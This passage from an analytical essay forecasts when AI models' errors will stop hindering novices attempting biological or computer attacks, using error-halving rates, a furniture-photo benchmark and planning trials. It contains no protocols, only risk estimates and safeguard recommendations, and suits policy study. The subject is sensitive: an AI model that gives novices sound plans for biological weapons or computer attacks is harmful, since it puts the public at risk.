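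Models may also soon catch more errors in physical work. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The share of wrong answers halved about every five months. Spotting a mistake in half-built furniture is much closer to helping a confused beginner than answering an exam question is. If a similar improvement carried over to laboratory photographs, the error rate would fall and the detection rate would rise, and biology's end date could be in 2028.

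Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress before, when o3 matched the best virologists more than five years earlier than the median expert forecast. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their computer-based trial that, before a model is released, governments and developers should either show that it doesn't make dangerous biology much easier or greatly strengthen its safeguards. Models' errors could stop hindering misuse before a laboratory trial settles the question.

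### Why it could last longer

Reliability may come later than a steady halving of errors would suggest, because the last errors are probably harder to remove than the first. Developers can train models on problems that a program can score, but a failed physical project gives slow and ambiguous feedback. Voting and review also don't catch errors that several models have learned from the same sources.

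Suppose biology starts with a halving time of eight months and each halving takes a quarter longer than the one before. The halfway date then comes only about five months later, but the end date moves from spring 2030 to autumn 2033. Early progress would look almost the same with or without this slowdown, so a forecaster who had seen only the first two halvings could easily miss the end date by three years.

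The practical evidence is another reason to be cautious about early dates. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues did far worse than forecasters expected, even though they had no need to hide. A real project has more stages than a planning trial covers, and every doubling of the number of steps adds another eight months to the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still constrain people seeking such weapons.

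For attacks on computer systems, the case for earlier dates is stronger, because models already complete long attacks in tests and attackers already use them successfully. For biology, the two cases are partly compatible, because rapid progress on plans and photographs supports an early halfway date, while slow feedback and shared errors mainly delay the end date. The most likely outcome is therefore several years in which some novices get a sound plan from a model while many others still get one with a mistake that would make it fail.
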